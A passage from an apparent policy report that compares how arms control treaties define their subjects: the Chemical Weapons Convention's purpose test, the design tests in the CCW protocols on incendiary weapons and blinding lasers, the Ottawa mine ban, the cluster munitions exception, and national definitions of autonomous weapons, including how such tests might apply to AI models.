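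In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue that tear gas is also a toxic chemical and therefore subject to the general purpose criterion. On this reading, an army that stockpiles CS in long-range artillery shells already possesses chemical weapons, because no police force needs such shells. The US government has maintained that riot control agents are not chemical weapons and that only the separate ban on use applies to them.

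The drafters also did not define "method of warfare". Clinton (1994) noted this in *Message to the Senate on the Impact of the Chemical Weapons Convention* and offered an American interpretation. Troops could still use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war, but not on combatants. They also could not use it where combatants and civilians were mixed, which ruled out using it to rescue aircrew or to respond to attackers hiding behind civilians, both of which Ford's order had allowed.

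The Senate rejected this concession. It approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, on the condition that the president "take no measure" to alter or eliminate Executive Order 11850, which allows American soldiers to use tear gas in some battles. The president also had to certify that the treaty left American forces free to use tear gas, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping operations and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party. Clinton accepted these terms the next day, in a message that the Acronym Institute reproduces. The United States therefore kept the order in force when it joined the Convention, which bans tear gas as a method of warfare. The Convention doesn't permit reservations to its articles, so the Senate's condition limits the president but doesn't change the country's obligations to other members.

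### Herbicides: a sentence in the preamble

The 1969 resolution covered chemicals toxic to "man, animals and plants". Article II mentions only humans and animals, so a chemical that kills only plants is outside the definition. A chairman's proposal from 1986 would have banned herbicides "as a method of warfare" in the treaty itself while allowing every other use. Its supporters included the Soviet Union. The United States wanted to keep the right, under the 1975 order, to clear vegetation around its bases, and some countries thought a reference to existing treaties would be enough.

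The preamble of the final text recognizes that existing agreements and principles of international law prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare. This let each side keep its view of what those agreements prohibit. The United States could sign without conceding that they restricted it any further, and countries that considered the Vietnam spraying illegal could point to the word "recognizing". Courts and governments may use a preamble to interpret a treaty, but it creates no duty of its own. The Convention does not define herbicides, require states to declare stocks of them or provide for inspections. The International Enforcement Law Reporter missed the difference between recognizing a prohibition and creating one when it wrote that the treaty "bars" herbicides in war.

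The gap for herbicides is narrower than it looks, because a herbicide that also poisons people is a toxic chemical under the Convention. Agent Orange, for instance, contained dioxin, though its users would have said they intended only to destroy trees.

### Dates that decide who pays

Gas shells from the world wars are still buried in many countries. A treaty that obliged every state to destroy the chemical weapons on its territory would have made China pay to clean up those the Japanese army left there in 1945. According to the chairman's note, which names no countries, some delegations objected that this would "punish the victim". Many others insisted that the duty should remain with the state where the weapons are.

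An Indonesian ambassador, S. Brotodiningrat, led the consultations that produced a compromise. Article I obliges a member to destroy "chemical weapons" that it owns or that lie in territory it controls, but "all chemical weapons" that it abandoned in another member's territory. According to the chairman, this difference in wording was a precondition for the deal. It apparently allowed a country in China's position to deny responsibility for the clean-up. The definitions in Article II settled the rest of the compromise by setting two dates.

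| What someone finds | How the Convention classifies it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A German gas shell left in Belgium in 1918 | Old, because it dates from before 1925 | Belgium, which can treat it as toxic waste |
| A Japanese mustard shell left in China in 1945 | Abandoned, because Japan left it after 1 January 1925 without China's consent | Japan supplies the money, experts and equipment, and China cooperates |
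| A shell from 1944, rusted beyond use, in the country that made it | Old, because it dates from 1925–46 and no longer works | That country, under lighter rules |
| The same shell in working order | An ordinary chemical weapon | That country, under the full rules for destruction |

The 1925 cutoff has a legal rationale, since the Geneva Protocol dates from that year. It also spared Germany the cost of clearing the battlefields of the First World War. The duty to destroy weapons factories has a similar cutoff and covers only plants designed, built or used for the purpose since 1 January 1946. The American paper of 1983 had left this date blank. Members also need not declare weapons that they dumped at sea before 1985, or that have stayed buried on their own territory since before 1977. These exemptions suited the many governments that had dumped or buried surplus gas after 1945.

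These clauses are unusually precise, and Japan's duty to pay has been clear without any new interpretation. Japan and China confirmed it in a memorandum in 1999. Destroying the weapons has still been slow. In 2003 construction workers in the Chinese city of Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard agent, which killed one person and injured more than forty others. The Convention's original deadline for destruction was 2007, but the two governments have extended it repeatedly. Under a 2022 plan, work at Haerbaling, the largest site, was due to finish in 2027.

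### What "law enforcement" turned out to allow

In early 1992 the draft permitted toxic chemicals for "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes". The final text reads "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "domestic" applies only to riot control in this version, which suggests that law enforcement can also take place abroad, perhaps in a peacekeeping mission. The Convention doesn't define law enforcement, and apart from banning the most dangerous listed chemicals, it doesn't specify what police may use.

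Russia's response to a hostage crisis in October 2002 exposed the problem. Chechen gunmen had taken more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Special forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the effects of the gas and poor medical care afterwards. Russian officials argued that the Convention did not prohibit the drug. Their argument was plausible, because ending a siege at home is law enforcement. A critic could answer that the chemical's type and quantity did not fit that purpose, since it killed roughly 15 per cent of the hostages. But no text made this explicit, and other armies could see that such a drug might have military uses.

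Members took 19 years to close this gap. Williams reported that delegates at one review conference informally agreed on wording, but the US delegation raised legal questions, Washington's answers came too late, and the wording was dropped. On 1 December 2021, the annual conference of members adopted an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. It passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against it. The sponsors included Australia and the United States, which had wanted a broad exemption for disabling chemicals in 1992.

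Such a repair would have been impossible in the CCW, where Russia alone could have blocked it. The repair is also modest. The members interpreted the treaty without amending it, fewer than half of them voted in favour, and the decision applies only to aerosolised drugs of this kind.

The rule on tear gas also became an issue in the war in Ukraine. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that a grenade and soil from a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region contained CS, a type of tear gas. In February and June 2025 it reported finding CS in samples from other incidents. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied using chemical weapons and made accusations of its own. The OPCW's experts had no mandate to determine who was responsible.

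The Convention affected Russia's argument differently in the two cases. In 2002 Russia admitted using the drug and argued that this was legal. In 2024 it denied the facts, because firing CS into a trench is plainly a method of warfare, even if the phrase is vague in borderline cases. But by permitting police use, the Convention also makes violations easier to commit. An army can lawfully hold thousands of tear gas grenades, so inspectors can't prove a violation just by finding them. The violation occurs only when they are used against enemy soldiers.

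### Short lists for the inspectors

Inspectors could not check the intended use of every toxic chemical, so the drafters kept the definition broad and tied routine inspection to three lists of chemicals, called the Schedules. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's authority for the Convention, says the chemicals were selected based on their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial use. The idea of grading chemicals by risk goes back to a Swedish proposal in the mid-1980s.

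| Chemical | List | When its makers or users must report |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin, sulphur mustard | Schedule 1 | Nearly all production, and no member may hold more than 1 tonne of such chemicals in total |
| Thiodiglycol | Schedule 2 | A plant makes, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne a year |
| Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Schedule 3 | A plant makes more than 30 tonnes a year |
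| Most other organic chemicals | None | A site makes more than 200 tonnes a year |
| Chlorine | None | Never |

Negotiators argued hardest over the unlisted organic chemicals. Some wanted inspectors to examine a few plants thoroughly, some wanted a light check on a great many, and others wanted no inspections beyond Schedule 3. The chairman proposed a broad duty to report but put off inspections of these plants until the fourth year, when members would have some experience. He also set a lower reporting threshold, 30 tonnes, for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because plants that handle these could more easily switch to making nerve agents or mustard.

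A chemical that isn't listed can still be a chemical weapon. Chlorine appears on no Schedule, yet OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped cylinders of it on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The same year, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the drafters had not listed. The general purpose criterion made it a chemical weapon anyway, and members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first change to the Schedules since the treaty entered into force.

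Challenge inspections were meant to cover what routine visits miss. In 1984 Bush offered to open all American government and military facilities at short notice. The Soviet Union objected that the offer spared private companies, which do most of the manufacturing in the United States, and rejected compulsory inspections until 1987. By 1992 negotiators were arguing over how long a suspected state could have to prepare. Proposals ranged from a few hours to six months, and the chairman settled on up to 48 hours normally and 120 at most. The inspected state may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by closing certain rooms to inspectors, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous request.

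No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has publicly accused several members of violations without requesting one. A government may fear a request against itself in return, or the exposure of its intelligence sources. An inspection that found nothing would also clear the accused state. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but the absence of requests is poor evidence that it did.

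The record on declared weapons is far better. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of this stockpile in July 2023 under OPCW supervision. A purpose-based definition was easier to apply to destruction because an owner who declares a stockpile has already admitted what it is for.

### How far the model fits AI

Like thiodiglycol, a general-purpose AI model has both civilian and military uses. The same model can summarize contracts for a bank or rank targets for an army, so a ban on the model itself would be as unacceptable as a ban on ink. A treaty could instead presume that any model above some level of capability is restricted unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Inspectors could then use training compute as they use the Schedules, to decide where to look but not what is forbidden.

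The condition on types and quantities is hard to apply to AI models. Making ink uses up thiodiglycol, so a warehouse holding 300 tonnes needs an explanation. Running a model does not use it up. A single copy can serve a bank in the morning and an army in the afternoon, and making another costs almost nothing. The number of processors that a headquarters reserves for targeting might serve as a rough equivalent of quantity, but staff could reassign them with a few commands. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) could indicate purpose, as when a ministry trains a model on thousands of aerial pictures of tanks, but a capable enough model might not need the extra training.

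Making chemical weapons also takes time and equipment, and each step, from synthesizing the agent to filling and storing the shells, leaves evidence of intent. By contrast, an officer can change an AI model's purpose by typing an instruction. The attack drone that searches for a new target after losing the marked one raises the same problem, since its owner can install that function the night before a battle. Inspecting the chips or the model is a separate difficulty.

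The political conditions differ even more. By the time the Convention's negotiators met, governments had condemned poison gas for most of a century, and many officers doubted its military value. The drafters could therefore treat poisoning as illegitimate in war and then argue about exceptions. States have no comparable agreement on AI. Most armed forces regard finding and ranking targets as normal work, so a list of permitted military purposes might include nearly everything critics want to ban. The dispute over "law enforcement" suggests that, under a purpose test, each government would then defend its own programs as serving a permitted purpose.

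Kastan (2012), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Riot Control Agents*, uses the example of tear gas to argue that rules on methods of warfare adapt to new technology better than flat bans on weapons. Such rules would suit AI, because a rule against attacking people whom no human has chosen as targets could apply to any model or drone. But the Convention has both kinds of rule, and its inspectors spent most of their time on chemicals they could measure in tonnes.

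## Definition by design, and exclusions written around existing weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies chemicals by what their owner intends to do with them, and that can change at any time. Most treaties on conventional weapons instead use a design test, which classifies a weapon by the purpose it was built for. That purpose doesn't change after the weapon is made, but many weapons have several purposes, and the army that owns one usually decides which is the main one. Between 1980 and 2008, negotiators tried "primarily designed", "specifically designed" and simply "designed" in agreements on incendiary weapons, lasers and mines, and they added a long technical exception to a ban on cluster munitions. Under each agreement, some armies kept weapons that slightly different wording would have covered.

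### Incendiary weapons: "primarily designed"

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* was adopted in 1980 as Protocol III to the CCW. Its drafters were thinking mostly of napalm, the jellied petrol that American aircraft had dropped on Vietnam. The protocol defines an incendiary weapon as any munition "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people by means of a chemical reaction. It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are "incidental", such as tracers, flares and smoke shells. It also excludes munitions that combine fire with blast, fragments or armour penetration, as long as the fire is not specifically designed to burn people.

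White phosphorus munitions fall outside Protocol III's rules on incendiary weapons because of the protocol's definition and its exclusion for smoke munitions. The chemical ignites on contact with air and gives off thick white smoke. *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* (Christensen, 2016) describes how armies use it to hide troops, mark targets, light up a battlefield and drive enemy soldiers out of cover. *Strengthening the Humanitarian Protections of Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 2011) reports that a typical 155 mm shell scatters 116 wedges over a radius of up to 125 metres, and that each burns at about 815°C. But armies buy the shell to make smoke, so burning people is not its primary purpose.

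Human Rights Watch points out that the exclusion might even cover a smoke shell that a commander fires to burn people. In Fallujah in 2004, US forces used white phosphorus against Iraqi fighters for "the combined effects of the fire and smoke". Those shells would have counted as incendiary weapons in that attack if the definition depended on use rather than design.

The states that owned white phosphorus may have written the definition to suit themselves, but the evidence is incomplete. In 1979, thirteen states, including Austria, Egypt, Mexico and Sweden, had proposed a total ban on using incendiary weapons, and Article 36's *Challenging incendiary weapons* blames the protocol's weak boundaries on "militarized states". The smoke exclusion was certainly deliberate, since it names smoke systems, but it is much harder to show who wanted the word "primarily", or why. Carnahan, who was a member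 of the American delegation, writes in *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that hardly any meaningful public record of the negotiations exists.

The definition also mattered less because the best-known users of white phosphorus were not bound by Protocol III. The United States had not joined when it fought in Fallujah. Israel had not joined when it fired white phosphorus over Gaza in 2009, killing at least 12 civilians, and it still has not. *Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) documents 23 cases of Israeli forces using white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. A wider definition would not have bound Israel, though it might have led to stronger diplomatic criticism of the attacks. Docherty argues that bursting white phosphorus shells over populated areas is already illegal under the general laws of war because it is indiscriminate.

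The United States also protected itself with a reservation when it joined in January 2009. According to the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), the government had held the protocol back because of military concerns. It then drafted a reservation that would let American forces use incendiary weapons against military targets in populated areas if they judged that this would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. The State Department gave the reasonable example of a store of biological agents, which fire would destroy but explosives might spread, though the reservation is not limited to such cases.

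Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic proposed in 2011 to replace the design test with an effect test. A smoke shell would be exempt only if its incendiary effects were both minimal and incidental, and nobody could use it deliberately to start fires. The effect test would fit the treaty's purpose much better, but the effect of white phosphorus depends partly on how troops fire it, so states would have to agree on the conditions under which to judge a munition. Christensen notes that illumination rounds work best when they burst 500 metres up, where their fragments pose little danger to people below.

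Widening Protocol III's definition of incendiary weapons to include white phosphorus would still leave a gap in the rules. The protocol forbids dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on military targets among civilians, but it lets artillery fire them at such targets if the targets are clearly separate from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. Armies mostly fire white phosphorus from artillery, so the weaker rule would cover most of its use.

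None of this has reached negotiation. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, Ireland proposed only informal consultations on the protocol, and Russia and Cuba blocked them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Unchecked Harm* (2022). Ten states asked for consultations again in 2024, and Russia blocked those too, according to *Incendiary Weapons* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Incendiary Weapons* suggests moving the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Under consensus, a state that dislikes a definition has to block it before it is adopted, because any state that likes it can block every later attempt to change it.

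### Blinding lasers: "specifically designed"

CCW members adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Protocol IV) in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It forbids them to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". "Specifically" sounds narrower than "primarily", but the words about combat functions make the test stricter in one respect. The ban covers a laser built mainly to measure distances if it is also designed to blind enemy gunners. If Protocol III had similar wording, an army could not exempt a shell that it meant to burn people merely by showing that the shell's main purpose was to produce smoke.

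Plenty of military lasers remained lawful:

- rangefinders, and the designators that guide bombs to a target
- dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight for a short time
- lasers built to damage cameras and other sensors
- high-energy lasers for shooting down missiles or drones

The ban protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Binoculars and gunsights concentrate light, so a laser aimed at a tank's sight can blind the gunner looking through it. The protocol does not prohibit a laser designed to do only that. It also excludes blinding as a side effect of legitimate use, although armies must take feasible precautions against it. The drafters defined blindness as sight worse than 20/200, measured with both eyes. A person with 20/200 sight sees at 20 feet roughly what other people can see at 200.

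Dazzlers show how much the test relies on the manufacturer. A beam that is harmless at 300 metres may cause lasting damage at 10. An inspector could measure the beam's power but would still need to know the distance at which the manufacturer expected soldiers to use the dazzler.

The argument that narrow wording made the ban possible rests largely on a change in the US position. In January 1995 the US delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later the United States accepted the protocol. When President Clinton sent it to the Senate, he wrote that American forces did not need blinding lasers. The State Department welcomed the protocol's clarification that other battlefield lasers were legitimate, which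 addressed Matheson's objection.

That explanation is convincing but incomplete. Under consensus, the United States could have blocked a ban that threatened its rangefinders. But the Red Cross and other groups had also campaigned hard against blinding, and the ban required the Pentagon to give up little. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls this the first ban in over a century on a specific weapon before its widespread deployment. A few such weapons were on the way, though, including the ZM-87, which a Chinese state company had advertised at arms fairs in 1995, so the ban closed off a market that was beginning to open.

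### Anti-personnel mines: deleting "primarily"

The Vienna conference did not agree on its other task, revising the CCW's protocol on mines, which members finished in May 1996. The new text, Amended Protocol II, defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) opposed "primarily" because a manufacturer could claim a different main purpose. A mine that could destroy a tank but also exploded when a child stepped on it might then count as an anti-tank mine.

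Germany and more than 20 other delegations had a narrower concern. Armies often fit anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when an enemy tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person triggers the explosion, these mines might count as anti-personnel mines without some qualification. The delegations declared that they understood the word "primarily" to mean that an anti-handling device does not make an anti-tank mine an anti-personnel mine.

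Campaigners and sympathetic governments then left the CCW to negotiate the total ban that became the Ottawa Convention. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were in the ICRC's delegation, describe the change in wording in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. Austria's first draft kept "primarily", and governments were about evenly split over it at a meeting in February 1997. Austria's second draft, in March, deleted the word and wrote the German declaration into the definition, so that an anti-handling device does not by itself turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine.

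This replaced a vague qualification that might have covered many kinds of mine with an exception covering only one. It also tested what governments had wanted, because those concerned only about anti-handling devices lost nothing, while any that still wanted looser wording had to say which other weapon they meant to keep.

Some American systems scatter anti-tank mines together with small anti-personnel mines, which stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States wanted a definition that permitted these systems, as well as an exemption for Korea, at the final negotiations in Oslo that September. The other delegations refused both. The result favoured the German way of protecting an anti-tank mine, with an anti-handling device, over the American one, although the two do the same job. The distinction had a humanitarian basis, because a separate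 small mine can kill anyone who walks into it, whereas an anti-handling device should kill only someone who tampers with the mine. It also suited the states that were taking part and ready to sign.

Whether a mine with an anti-handling device counts as an anti-personnel mine depends on how sensitive the device is. Following a British proposal, the delegates defined the device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Several states therefore argued that a mine that explodes at a mere touch must count as an anti-personnel mine, because a passer-by could set it off innocently. The treaty doesn't specify how much force a mine must withstand. An engineer could measure that force, but the parties would first have to agree on a figure.

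Delegates also rejected Australia's proposal to exempt mines that could harm only combatants, apparently because nobody believed that such mines existed. They accepted Australia's suggestion that the definition covered anything improvised or adapted to work as an anti-personnel mine, such as an artillery shell rigged to a tripwire, even though the shell was not designed as a mine. Canada's legislation makes this explicit by covering mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person.

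### Cluster munitions: the sensor-fuzed exception

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions. In the 1960s and 1970s, aircraft dropped hundreds of millions of these submunitions on South-East Asia. Many failed to explode and went on killing people for decades. After five years of talks, states in the CCW had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Norway and other governments organised separate negotiations, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

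The convention bans cluster munitions completely, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes any munition that meets all five conditions on a list, which EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions* reproduces. SMArt 155, the German shell among the six reference cases, meets all five, as does BONUS, a similar shell developed by Sweden and France.

| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | SMArt 155 and BONUS |
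|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Explosions across a wide area, and large numbers of duds | Two in each shell |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | Small bomblets that are easy to overlook or pick up | Yes; about 6.5 kilograms for BONUS |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Submunitions that explode wherever they land | Sensors search for a vehicle during the fall |
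| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Live submunitions left behind when they find no target | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Duds that stay dangerous for years | Yes; a dud needs its battery to explode |

Only some sensor-fuzed weapons meet the conditions on the list. ARES's *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021) covers the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon and the Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D along with the two European shells. The American bomb releases 40 small warheads from ten canisters, and the Russian one carries 15 submunitions. Both search for individual vehicles, as the European shells do, but fail the first condition. Germany, France and Sweden joined the convention, while the United States and Russia neither joined nor took part in the talks, where each might have defended its own bomb.

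The match doesn't prove that anyone chose the number to suit European manufacturers, since any limit would have been somewhat arbitrary and nine duds are better than 15. But the negotiations do show that the exception was a concession to states that wanted to keep particular weapons. The draft that went to Dublin left subparagraph (c) empty, and governments seeking an exclusion had to argue for one. Germany had already presented sensor-fuzed weapons in the CCW as an alternative to cluster munitions.

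Several of those governments had also hoped to keep submunitions with self-destruct devices or low failure rates in tests, but they didn't succeed. Britain had defended its M85 on these grounds but gave it up during the conference. France withdrew its F.1 shell in connection with signing the convention, as Borrie (2009) notes in *Unacceptable Harm*. The F.1 scattered 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over at least 10,000 square metres, and these also had self-destruct devices. The five conditions allowed France to keep BONUS but not the F.1, which a looser exception could have covered.

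The humanitarian defence of the clause is that cluster munitions harmed civilians by striking a wide area and by leaving duds, and a shell with two heavy submunitions does little of either. Article 2(2)(c) opens by describing a munition that has five technical features "in order to avoid" both dangers. A lawyer could use this phrase to argue that a future weapon with all five features would still be illegal if it left many duds. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) keeps the features but omits the phrase, which makes the rule easier to apply but removes that argument.

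The conditions require a submunition to detect "a single target object", but not to distinguish an army truck from a civilian truck or bus. The drafters treated the ability to select a target without a person as a safeguard because the alternative was a bomblet that could not select targets at all. In the Geneva talks, a broad characterization of autonomous weapons might cover SMArt 155 because of this same ability. Its owners can cite the 2008 exception as evidence that many governments found such shells tolerable, but those governments were judging the danger from duds and wide-area attacks and did not settle whether a machine should choose what to hit.

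In November 2008, governments outside the Dublin agreement, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Finland, supported a CCW protocol that would have permitted all existing cluster munitions for up to 20 years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Move by US, Others to Support Cluster Munitions Fails* (2008). The protocol would have spared even the oldest and least reliable types, but the attempt failed. The Dublin exception, which made France scrap the F.1, looks fairly strict by comparison.

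### When a narrow definition removed a weapon, and when it protected one

A useful test of a definition is whether the weapons it leaves out cause the injury that prompted the treaty. Protocol III does badly, because white phosphorus burns people at least as severely as the weapons the protocol covers and can reignite when a nurse removes the bandages. Protocol IV does well, because rangefinders rarely blind anyone, though a powerful dazzler might at close range. The exception for sensor-fuzed shells also passes for the dangers that concerned the negotiators in Dublin. The Ottawa sentence on anti-handling devices passes only if states refuse to exempt mines that explode at a touch.

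A definition can also be judged by whether it made states give up weapons they owned. France and Britain scrapped submunitions they had thought worth keeping, so the definition of cluster munitions removed weapons even with its exception. Protocol IV required its members to give up much less. It mainly prevented a weapon from spreading, which may be the best a narrow definition can do before armies come to depend on a technology.

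Protocol III is a mixed case. Large air raids with incendiary bombs, like those on Dresden and Tokyo in 1945, have not occurred in recent years. The Harvard clinic credits public outrage and changes in the law, but guided bombs also gave air forces less reason to burn whole cities. Weapons that clearly meet the definition are still used on a smaller scale. In March 2025 South Sudan's air force dropped barrels of flammable liquid on villages, killing at least 58 people, and in November 2024 a Russian drone burned two ambulances at a hospital in Kherson. Rewriting "primarily designed" would not have prevented those attacks, which were failures of restraint and enforcement.

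A broad definition also leaves a state with fewer options if it later feels threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Lithuania has left the cluster convention as well. These governments wanted the option of using the banned weapons, and the treaties had no exception that allowed it. Germany did not have to choose between the cluster convention and its SMArt 155 shells, which it has sent to Ukraine while remaining a member.

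## How the military powers have defined autonomous weapons

CCW members have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so whether Germany's SMArt 155 shell counts as one remains unsettled. The Group of Governmental Experts (2018) recorded that some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others didn't want its absence to hold up the talks. By then several governments had written their own. The American definition covered weapons that had been in service since 1980, but no existing weapon met the French one.

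### The American definition: who picked the target

According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued this policy, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ..." without further operator input. The definition includes weapons that their crews can override, so it covers Phalanx.

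A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may search for potential targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a loitering munition does not count as autonomous if it is only waiting for a good moment to hit a target that a person designated.

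The distinction depends on what it means to select a target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that most definitions rely on this term although it has no authoritative meaning. Harpy's operators load the types of radar signal that it should attack, so one could argue that they have already selected the targets and Harpy merely finds them. The 2023 directive rules out this argument by defining "specific target group", a phrase that the 2012 directive used without a definition. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank or aircraft is too general. A type of radar must be too general as well, which makes Harpy autonomous.

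Missiles that search for a target after launch get easier treatment, counting as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. Two identical missiles could therefore fall into different categories if one were fired at a known column of tanks in an empty desert and the other down a busy road in the hope of finding a tank. A weapon can also fit both categories at once, because "can" in the definition of autonomous weapons refers to capability, while "intended" in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons refers to purpose. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells and can meet several of the Pentagon's definitions depending on its mode.

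Meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon does not make a weapon illegal, but three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field it. One exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects. Phalanx fits this exception exactly. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. As of 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon nevertheless thought it prohibited autonomous weapons.

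The 2023 revision also changed the rule for a drone that loses its video link. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if they lost communications, they would not attack targets that no operator had chosen. The new version omits that requirement and exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone whose software sometimes switched to the wrong truck after losing its link would have broken the old rule. It might qualify for the new exemption if nobody intended it to switch, although the directive's general requirements for testing and preventing unintended attacks would still apply.

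President Trump ordered another update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to complete it. No revised text appears to be public yet. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty revision. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the secretary announced the command on 30 September to strengthen the military's drone operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If that report uses the directive's definitions, narrowing them would mean that Congress is told about fewer weapons, even if the weapons themselves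 stay the same.

### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC describes autonomous weapons in much the same words, as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. But it has no separate category for carefully aimed munitions, so SMArt 155 counts as autonomous. The ICRC has also treated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because they explode in response to whatever triggers them. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* likewise includes mines among weapons that operate autonomously once someone activates them.

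No army would accept a ban on everything this definition covers. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended prohibiting only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting where, for how long and against what armies use the others. Norway described autonomous weapons in similar terms at the GGE's first meeting in 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, but included only systems that use lethal force.

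### Machines that understand orders or know themselves

Britain defined autonomous systems much more narrowly, requiring that they be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". Its Ministry of Defence used this basic test in both a 2011 doctrine note (JDN 2/11) and its August 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft (JDP 0-30.2). British delegates described autonomy in similar terms at the 2017 meeting.

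An operator tells Harpy to attack certain radars within a certain area. To be autonomous in the British sense, a system would have to take an order such as "stop the enemy from crossing the river" and work out whether to destroy the bridge or block the road. Under this definition, any weapon that follows preset criteria is only automated, however long it operates alone. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* argues that the British definition seems to require something close to general artificial intelligence, and that states are very unlikely to want such a weapon. A promise never to build one would therefore not have restricted Britain in practice in 2011. It might be more restrictive now, because AI models can interpret fairly general orders.

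A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition of autonomous weapons was out of step with those of most other governments. The Ministry of Defence later abandoned it and in 2023 told another Lords committee that it had no operative definition. That year Britain joined the United States and four other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons (CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1).

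In its April 2018 statement on definitions to the GGE, Germany treated the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as indispensable to autonomy. An engineer can check whether a weapon's software learns in use, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness in a machine. Germany could therefore have agreed to ban all weapons that met this condition, and inspectors would have had no way to identify one.

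France had proposed a different condition in an informal paper of 2016. The weapon had to operate with no human supervision at all and no link of any kind to the military chain of command. The paper stated that such weapons did not yet exist. Taken literally, the condition might cover the Franco-Swedish BONUS shell, because nobody can communicate with the shell after it is fired. France didn't intend this reading, since it said that no such weapon existed.

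In 2022 France and Germany adopted a common approach in a paper with six other European states (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.7). The eight states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Self-awareness would no longer be a criterion. SMArt 155 and BONUS would probably belong to the regulated group.

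### China's five conditions

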